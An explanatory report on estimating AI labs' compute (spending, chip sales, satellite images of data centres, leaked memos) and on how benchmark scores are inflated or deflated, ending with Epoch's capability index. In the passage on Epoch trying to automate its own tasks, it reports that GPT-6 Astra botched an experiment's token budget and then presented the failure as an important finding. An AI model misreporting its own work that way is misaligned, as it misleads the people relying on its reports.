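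Suppose, then, that Anthropic paid $1.50 for its long-term capacity and $4.50 for the rest, and that the whole bill bought chip time:

$4.9 billion ÷ $1.50 + $5.0 billion ÷ $4.50 ≈ 4.4 billion H100e-hours

The third quarter has 2,208 hours, so Anthropic had an average of about 2.0 million H100e. For training, assume that the chips work in 16-bit arithmetic, at half their 8-bit speed, and reach 40% utilization:

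4.4 × 10⁹ hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about twelve times the training compute of Grok 4, in three months.

The estimate depends most on the assumed price. If Anthropic had paid $1.50 for all its compute, the same bill would have covered 3.0 million H100e, and at $4.50 it would have covered 1.0 million. Some of the $9.9 billion presumably went to things other than chips.

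Known deals and buildings suggest that 2.0 million H100e is about right. Epoch put Anthropic at 1.19 million at the end of 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's main Amazon campus gained about 200,000. In May, Anthropic rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e, and part of its larger neighbour, Colossus 2. The total is almost 1.7 million, not counting the Colossus 2 share or any other new capacity.

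### Counting chips as they leave the factory

An analyst can also start from the companies that sell the chips:

H100e sold ≈ revenue from AI chips ÷ average price per chip × H100e per chip

Epoch AI does this for Nvidia quarter by quarter, because the mix of models changes. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing but not how many of each chip it sold, so Epoch splits the revenue using remarks from earnings calls and estimated prices. If it assumes too low a price, it counts too many chips. Nvidia has given one useful check, a public statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. (The H100 is a Hopper chip and the GB200 uses Blackwell chips.)

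Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and buys most of them through Broadcom. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before, and that the compute in those shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips are also more powerful. That one quarter's shipments had more computing power than Epoch thinks OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

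Chips can take months to start running after they leave the factory. Epoch assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters, but has little hard evidence for it. The cloud company CoreWeave once needed about three months to install hardware and later cut this to weeks. In early 2025, overheating racks held up many GB200 systems for months after customers received them. These delays matter because the industry is growing so fast that recent purchases make up a big part of every fleet. Epoch estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025 but had only 3.4 million in operation.

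Then the analyst has to work out who uses the chips, which is harder. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud in 2025. But Cloud also runs Google DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and the other half includes search and advertising. Epoch guesses that DeepMind used about 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the internal half, or 46% overall:

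3.4 million × 0.46 ≈ 1.6 million H100e

Epoch's range for everything Google owns runs from 4.25 to 5.85 million, so the top is 1.4 times the bottom. For DeepMind alone the top is 2.5 times the bottom, because DeepMind's share is harder to estimate than Google's total. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's compute, but Epoch points out that this fits badly with the even split between Cloud and internal use. DeepMind's training and consumer products together would take up all or nearly all of the internal half.

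Meta poses the same problem, since its advertising and recommendation systems also need huge numbers of GPUs. Epoch estimates that Meta's frontier lab uses 33% to 80% of the company's compute, a range it calls "vibe-sy".

### Measuring buildings

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI describes identifying chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images, measuring them, and using their size to infer how much power the whole site can draw. It then checks the result against permits and company statements. A site's total power is typically about 1.3 times the power of its computers, known as IT power. The rest of the sum is

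H100e ≈ total power ÷ 1.3 × H100e per unit of IT power

The last factor depends on the type of chip, which a satellite cannot see, and this is the main source of error once the power is known. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 1.112 million H100e and 946 megawatts for SpaceX's site in Memphis, and these figures put the Memphis site ahead of New Carlisle, which Epoch's overview still lists as the largest. Horinger has about 18% as much power as Colossus 2 but only about 7% as much compute, because Huawei's Ascend chips provide about 480 H100e per megawatt, against nearly 1,200 for the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2.

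An analyst who measured only power would therefore overestimate Horinger's compute by a factor of two and a half. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put the campus's IT capacity for AI at up to 286 megawatts. If Huawei filled all of that with the same chips, Horinger would have about 12% of Colossus 2's present compute. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, so the comparison is some evidence of the country's position, though a single site doesn't show China's total compute.

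Satellite images are most useful for checking exaggerated claims. In early 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, but Epoch's image showed cooling equipment for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch's model estimated that the site had 110,000 GB200 chips that January. At about 2.1 kilowatts each, those would draw about 230 megawatts, which is consistent with the image but not the announcement. SpaceX later reported 1.0 gigawatt as of the end of March, but that figure combined Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

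*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also argues that permits and company publications aren't enough by themselves. It recommends satellite images as one way to verify future international agreements on AI. Its author had worked on Epoch's data-centre project, so the report isn't really independent of Epoch's work.

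A building's owner may also rent out the chips inside. SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use some of them. Adding up buildings by owner would credit SpaceXAI with computing power that a competitor pays for.

OpenAI's compute is easier to estimate because the company has published its power capacity: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's purchases each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, allowing for delivery delays, and gets about 890 H100e per megawatt. It is still unclear whether OpenAI meant IT power or total power, though Epoch gives IT power a 90% chance. If OpenAI meant total power, it would have had only a little over a million H100e.

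### Using a leaked figure

Anthropic had published no such number for 2025. OpenAI, however, wrote a memo for its investors estimating that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and the memo leaked. Epoch multiplied a slightly lower central value by 865 H100e per megawatt, to allow for Anthropic's many less efficient Trainium2 chips:

1,377 megawatts × 865 ≈ 1.19 million H100e

OpenAI was describing a rival to people it wanted money from, so it had a reason to make Anthropic look small. It also may not have known the true figure. Epoch therefore widened the range and looked for evidence that didn't come from OpenAI.

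Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, whereas the memo puts its power at about three quarters of OpenAI's. If Anthropic had paid the same prices as OpenAI and grown at the same pace during the year, its bill would imply about 0.7 million H100e, below the bottom of Epoch's range. The true figure could be higher, because Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year and its Google and Amazon chips are probably cheaper.

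The buildings support the higher figure. Epoch estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic held about 470,000 H100e by the end of 2025. An Amazon site in Mississippi, with about 200,000, probably served Anthropic too. These two sites account for nearly all of the 0.7 million, and Anthropic was also renting large numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs, so the memo looks roughly right.

Epoch's estimates of Anthropic's compute rise almost sixfold in a year, from 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024 to 1.19 million at the end of 2025. Some of this apparent growth may come from a change of method, because the first estimate is based on spending and the second on power, and the two methods give very different results for Anthropic in 2025.

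### What the total says about one training run

An outsider who knew a company's exact total compute still could not tell from that alone how much went into final training runs, because the company also needs chips for inference and experiments.

The most detailed breakdown is Epoch's study of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, which also estimated the chips and training time for GPT-4.5. OpenAI spent about $7 billion, of which about $2 billion went to inference and $5 billion to research and development. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and unreleased models. At $2 per H100-hour, Epoch's ranges for chips and days put the cost of training GPT-4.5 at $170 million to $790 million, or 3% to 16% of the spending on research compute.

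That was two years ago, when OpenAI was much smaller. Newer figures mostly separate research from inference but don't isolate the final runs. In 2025, OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion on research, about half of its compute budget. For Anthropic in the same year, Epoch AI relied on press reports that the company had spent $4.1 billion on training and made a 40% gross margin on $4.5 billion of revenue. The other 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, would be the cost of inference.

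The newest evidence comes from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of it went on research and development, and less than a third on serving customers. This is a little surprising, because Anthropic's revenue was growing extremely fast, and serving customers might have been expected to leave less compute for research.

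If Anthropic had used every chip for one training run throughout the third quarter, the run would have used 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but no company does that. A more realistic guess is between 6 × 10²⁶ and 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, assuming that two thirds of the compute goes to research, that the same pace continues for a year, and that one run gets the same share as GPT-4.5 did at OpenAI. The low end is slightly more than Grok 4's training compute, and the high end is about five times Grok 4's.

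Anthropic therefore easily had enough compute for a larger training run than any in Epoch's public data. Its total compute doesn't show whether it carried one out, because the share a company gives to its largest run depends on its research plans. A lab that put most of its compute into reinforcement learning or many small experiments could have the same total as one training a very large model.

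### How far to trust a financial figure

Audited filings are the best source, because an outside accountant has checked them and the company can be sued over false statements. Some numbers in a filing are less reliable than others. For example, Anthropic's third-quarter results are unaudited, as EconoTimes notes in *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

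Filings are also easy to misread. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, and Downing, who counted $800 billion in chip contracts, described the same company's plans three days apart. After Anthropic amended the filing, the headline figure became $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments. None of these figures measures present compute. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that $213.8 billion of the commitments was conditional or could be cancelled, and calculated that Anthropic expected to pay about $45.8 billion under its firm long-term contracts in the year to September 2027. An analyst who put $895 billion into the spending formula would get a result about twenty times too high.

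Statements by companies come next, but their reliability varies. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its 2026 compute bill at $50 billion in sworn testimony, and a false statement under oath has consequences. Musk's gigawatt announcement was not made under oath. Even careful speakers can be vague. When Google's finance chief said that half of the company's compute went to Cloud, it wasn't clear whether this meant half of the power, the money or the chips.

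Press reports from unnamed sources are less reliable, but outsiders can hardly do without them. Epoch allows for an error of about 20% either way in The Information's figures for Anthropic's spending. Leaked documents tend to be better than leaked numbers, because a document shows how the company defined what it counted. Part of Anthropic's draft S-1 leaked in October 2026, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gave the company's first-half revenue as $16.3 billion. Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*, reported that the published filing had the same figure.

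Rumours and offhand comments are worth using only when there is no other evidence, and with very wide error bars. One of Epoch's sources for how Meta divided its GPUs among different uses was a podcast remark that 50 to 60% of them ran recommendation systems.

A leaked number can also be accurate but misleading. In September 2026 news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, its recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, had reached $70 billion. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) had put it at just over $40 billion in late August, and growth of about 70% in a month was implausible even for OpenAI. In October Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) said that the figure as usually calculated was about $50 billion. According to Axios's sources, the $70 billion had been adjusted upward to include all sales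 of OpenAI's models through partners, which is how Anthropic counts.

Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models on its cloud. When a customer paid Microsoft $100 for this in 2025, OpenAI recorded $20, its share of the sale. Since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, OpenAI has recorded nothing from these sales. Anthropic would record the full $100 for a similar sale through Amazon and enter Amazon's share as a cost. OpenAI had complained about the mismatch earlier in the year, estimating that its own accounting rules would reduce Anthropic's $30 billion by $8 billion.

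The mistake also distorts compute estimates. An analyst who assumed a 40% gross margin would infer $42 billion a year of inference costs from the higher revenue figure and $30 billion from the lower one. Much of the extra $12 billion would be for chips that Microsoft pays for and OpenAI doesn't control. The $70 billion figure was reasonable for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, but badly wrong for measuring how OpenAI's revenue changed from August to September.

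## What a single benchmark score tells an outsider

Outsiders can test a released model directly, without estimating chips and spending. The usual result is a benchmark score, the percentage of tasks the model gets right. That percentage also depends on the tester's choices, and it can be too high or too low.

### How testers produce a score

GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions that Denain compared with training compute, is among the simplest benchmarks. It has 198 questions, each with four possible answers. The tester writes a prompt telling the model how to respond, sends the questions, and runs a short program that finds the chosen letter in each reply. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four popular programs for running the test, and each uses a different prompt. Their default temperatures, which control how randomly the model picks its words, range from 0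 to 1.

Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and got average scores between 74% and 80%. A gap of that size can easily be chance. With n questions and a true success rate of p, the standard error of a score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 77% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Epoch saw a similar spread even when it kept the settings the same, so two models a few points apart may be equally good.

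Tests of AI agents have many more parts. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the code and a description of the problem, and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. It needs a scaffold (software that gives a model tools and lets it act over many steps), a computer to work on and a budget of tokens. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up in which a model can use 2 million tokens, plus 20 million that it only rereads. Epoch cuts off the network and deletes the project's later history, because either could contain the human solution. It also leaves out 16 problems that don't run reliably on its machines.

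These choices affect scores by very different amounts:

| What changed | Benchmark | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and temperature | GPQA Diamond | Within the range of chance |
| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11% for GPT-5, up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| OpenAI's newer interface instead of the older one | SWE-bench Verified | Up to 3% |
| MiniMax's own interface instead of the standard one | tau-bench, a customer service test | 23 percentage points |

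A tester who uses the same plain scaffold for every model can compare them fairly, but may underestimate what each can do with better tools. Adapting the scaffold to each model brings the score closer to the model's best performance, but the tester may end up tuning the scaffold to the test.

An agent's score can depend even on the computing resources it is given. Anthropic varied these resources on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Up to about three times the specified amount, extra resources mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, the agent began to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Looser limits help agents that use heavy software, while agents that write lean code can do well under tight ones, so a score means little unless the tester reports the limits.

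### Outsiders' scores and developers' scores

Outsiders are often worse than developers at elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance. Many of them reach a model through another company's servers, which can introduce faults. Epoch found hosts that returned empty or cut-off answers. Amazon's service did not receive the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss when requests came through a popular intermediary, so the model did equally well at all three levels. Hosts were worse at running newer models, which testers most want to evaluate quickly.

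Epoch itself has underestimated models. In February 2026 it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified and retested important models. Their scores rose significantly, though the models hadn't changed. A chart combining the old and new scores would have shown an apparent jump in capability that came from the new test setup. Epoch now shows only the newer results by default.

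Developers know their own models better than outsiders do, but they also want high scores and can choose the settings that produce them. On GPQA Diamond, this seems to have inflated scores little, if at all. Epoch AI compared its own score for the best model it had tested from each developer with the score the developer reported, and found no difference larger than chance would explain. This is good evidence against gross exaggeration, but Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the check would probably have missed an advantage of less than about 4 points. GPQA Diamond also gives developers few settings to choose from.

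OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got widely different scores on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI reported just over 25% in December 2024, and Epoch got about 10% when it tested the released model in April 2025. The two tests used different problem sets, which had 180 and 290 problems according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI may also have given the model more computing time. Both figures could be correct, but someone who had read only OpenAI's would have expected the released model to do much better on these problems than it did in Epoch's test.

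### Who had seen FrontierMath

Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had scored less than 2%, so o3's 25% looked like a breakthrough. The score drew further controversy when it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. An Epoch contractor complained in an online post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about this. Epoch had kept the problems unpublished, so readers of the original announcement had reason to think that no AI company could train on them.

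A developer with access to the solutions could benefit from them without training on them, by trying different prompts and scaffolds and keeping whichever scored best. This does not show that OpenAI did so, but an outsider could not rule it out.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see all the problems and solutions except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was holding back. The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly naming it as the funder, and OpenAI gave permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. But Epoch conceded that it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with contributors.

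Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose sponsors publicly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* now states OpenAI's support on the benchmark's page. Holding back 50 problems is the more useful change, because a model that had memorised the other answers should do noticeably worse on those 50. But Epoch was still finalising that set when it published its reply, so it came too late to check the December score. OpenAI's rivals may still be at a disadvantage, because Epoch can't show them the commissioned problems without OpenAI's written permission.

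### Fourteen months from 5% to 97.6%

FrontierMath's hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist several days. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. Latent Space gives a more exact figure of 97.6%.

In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had been rejecting correct answers to one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem and that another problem was faulty. That May, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes the June 2026 revision, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems and left 338, 43 of them in Tier 4. Scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to backlist's summary of Epoch's announcement, *FrontierMath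 v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

The corrections explain very little of the rise to 97.6%. Suppose 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could get credit for them. A score of 5% on the whole set would then be about 9% on the sound problems. Nearly all of the remaining increase must come from better models or better use of them.

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. On a test with 43 problems, each problem is worth 2.3 points, so a model that scores 97.6% has missed about one. Even a much better model could hardly score higher. Errors in the questions can make a test saturate sooner. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this happening to MMLU, a general knowledge test from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4% three years later, but since 2024 the best models have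 all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score above that range would be suspicious.

The best models can solve most of one test and still score poorly on a newer one. In November 2026, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test of expert work in fields such as chip design, finance and biology, on which the best model scored 12%. Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had almost finished Tier 4. The difference comes mainly from how hard each test was designed to be, and a reader who saw only one of the two scores would get a badly distorted picture of AI in late 2026. Combining many benchmarks on one scale reduces this problem, but some of the errors in the individual tests remain.

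### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was meant to be a cleaned-up version of an older test. In 2024 OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. One problem's tests called a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

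That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the full 500. Epoch had earlier estimated the error rate at 5 to 10%. If models could pass none of the faulty problems without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84%, only three points above the best result at the time.

Some models' training data contained test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. It is hard to avoid on this benchmark because the projects and their fixes are public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which could account for up to 6 points of its score. On one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the release notes of a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models over as many as 15 turns to test what they had memorized. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the description and the human fix for one problem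 when given only its identification number. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also recalled fixes in detail.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's models had led on the benchmark for most of its history, so OpenAI may have had less to lose by abandoning it. But OpenAI published examples from its own model as well as its competitors', and Epoch also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

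Faulty tests lower a score and contamination raises it, so the published number could be too high or too low for any given model. The two faults can also combine when a model has memorized the original fix. It can then use the function name the hidden tests expect, and outscore a model that is better at programming but has never seen the problem.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that recommendation too. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers and AI agents examined the benchmark's 731 public tasks, and OpenAI concluded that about 30% were broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since only about 70% of the tasks were sound, at least about 10 points of that top score must come from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. On others, models may have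 guessed or remembered what the tests required.

Newer material offers some protection against contamination. Epoch tested models on the video game Slay the Spire, which is nearly ten years old and much discussed online, and then on its 2026 sequel. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the original's hardest level and 35% at the sequel's. The sequel's hardest level is easier, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the model clearly wasn't relying only on what it had read about the old game. Epoch has also built a benchmark from mathematical problems that were unsolved when it chose them, so there were no answers to leak.

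Audits help too, though they tend to arrive late. In October 2026, Epoch reported on eight more benchmarks. It approved one, marked three as flawed, and could not judge the other four because too little information about them was public.

### Would anyone accept the work?

A project may still reject code that passes every test. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified. The solutions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers worked on three of the benchmark's projects and didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the code.

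METR also mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of those, which shows how subjective such decisions are. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the scores from automated tests, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke code elsewhere in the software or didn't really fix the problem.

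METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise after getting comments, and better prompts might have prevented many of the complaints about style. METR was also lenient in one respect, telling maintainers not to insist that the solutions include new tests.

The tests could also have been too strict, as OpenAI's audit suggests. METR checked 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected acceptable work. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's finding, because the sample is small and maintainers may turn down a working solution for other reasons. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the tests rejected much work that maintainers would have accepted.

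Whether this gap is growing matters to anyone following AI progress. METR found that the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a widening gap.

The models in METR's study are old by now, but Epoch has tried much newer ones on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research planning. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

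The researchers graded the results against lists of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. When asked to run a small experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 drew a chart that was too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch's graphics to copy from.

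*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covered the two newest models and four others. None of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's scale of general capability.

Epoch's test is small, and its staff might have graded strictly because they were judging whether AI could do their own jobs. The requirements the models met may also have been the easy ones, so the 65% doesn't mean that the models are two thirds of the way to replacing the staff. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task, which its staff now partly automate, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once models can do them, the average score could stay well below 100% while AI takes over more of the work.

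## Joining many benchmarks into one capability scale

Comparing a model that scored 12% on one test with a model that scored 80% on another requires knowing how hard each test is. Epoch AI tries to estimate this difficulty from the scores themselves in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one number per model, so an outsider can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if no single test usefully measures both.

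### Students who sat different exams

The method comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Suppose Anna gets 60% on a hard physics exam and Ben gets 80% on an easy one. Those marks alone don't show who is better. But if Carla took both exams and got 50% on the hard one and 90% on the easy one, Anna did better than Carla and Carla did better than Ben, so Anna is probably the strongest.

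Epoch AI's *Methodology* does the same for AI with three kinds of number. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Epoch uses the same S-curve to infer training compute from scores, but here capability takes the place of compute. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

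The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch's example uses two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. In WeirdML, models write working machine-learning code for unusual problems, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so for a model with an ECI of 150, 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966, and the predicted score is σ(0.966), or about 72%.

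| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty level much better than WeirdML does, but it is useful over a much narrower range. If the best models improve by 14 points a year on the capability scale, they will go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in about eleven months and on WeirdML in about two and a half years.

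### Linking the tests

Epoch knows only the scores, so it has to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together. It can do this because many models have results on several benchmarks.

Data that Epoch AI published for an earlier version of the index show how the links work. Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 17% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. Gemini 1.5 Flash has results on both tests, 82% on GSM8K and 4% on OTIS Mock AIME, so it was far better than Llama 2-7B and far worse than GPT-5. With results from dozens of models like it, software can estimate how far apart the two tests are in difficulty.

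*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the 2025 paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, just under a fifth of the possible combinations. The software started with the same values for every model and every benchmark, then took a few seconds to adjust them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The index ranks Google's models against its competitors', but Google DeepMind paid for the work and two of its researchers were co-authors.

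The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a steady rise in scores over time or with compute is a finding about the models. Epoch can study either relationship without the circularity that affects compute estimates based on benchmarks.

### What a point means

The equation depends only on α(C − D), so the benchmark scores can't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Predictions stay the same if you add 100 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. The original paper set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, which gave GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch rescaled the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has exactly 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, exactly 150. One unit on the paper's scale is about 24 ECI points.

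An ECI of 150 therefore has no meaning on its own, and a model with 150 isn't 15% better than one with 130. The difference between the two anchor models is easier to interpret. In Epoch's earlier data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% on the competition problems and 1% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, while GPT-5 scored 87% and 25%.

Scores also change after publication, because Epoch AI re-estimates every score when new results arrive. In data through December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1, though neither model had changed. Both differences were well within the margins of error, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one model is more capable than another.

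### The Bayesian version

Epoch changed its statistical method in November 2026. Until then it had calculated one best value for each model and estimated the uncertainty by refitting the index to hundreds of resampled versions of the data. Some of the resulting ranges were very lopsided. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 143.8, with a 90% range from 140.5 to 157.8.

Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. The software now produces thousands of complete sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes, each plausible given the scores. A model's ECI is its average across these sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. To compare two models, an analyst can count the sets in which the first is ahead. This works better than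 checking whether their intervals overlap, because some errors affect both models equally. For instance, if a benchmark is harder than Epoch thinks, every model with a good score on it should have a higher ECI.

The two anchor models have no intervals because Epoch fixes their scores at 130 and 150 in every set. The intervals for all other models describe their positions relative to those two.

The new version also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. If σ_b is a benchmark's typical error for a model that should score 50%, and μ is the expected score, then

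standard deviation = 2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ))

With σ_b at 0.10, the typical error is 10 percentage points for a model that should score 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%.

Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The original paper required four scores of any value, but three perfect scores and a zero would meet that rule and give very little information about a model's capability. Epoch AI keeps all the scores of models that qualify, including those near 0% or 100%.

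The probability distribution that Epoch uses can't produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. This is plausible because a score s affects a model's estimated capability through ln(s / (1 − s)), which is 4.6 for a score of 99%, 6.9 for 99.9% and 9.2 for 99.99%. A perfect score gives Epoch no basis for choosing among these values. The problem matters most for the newest models, which have the most scores of 100% and attract the most attention.

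### Testing the method

The original paper's most basic test of the method was how well one number per model could reproduce the benchmark scores. On average, it explained 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results and 71% on those with more than 25. The fit used these same scores, so the results don't show how well the method predicts new data, but they do show that models that are good at one benchmark tend to be good at others.

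A better test used METR's time horizons, which are not part of the index. The paper fitted a line relating capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both. For the remaining models, the line explained 85% of the variation. The same test on each of the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data gave a median of 62%. FrontierMath reached 97%, but with only about ten models. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points on the index corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon.

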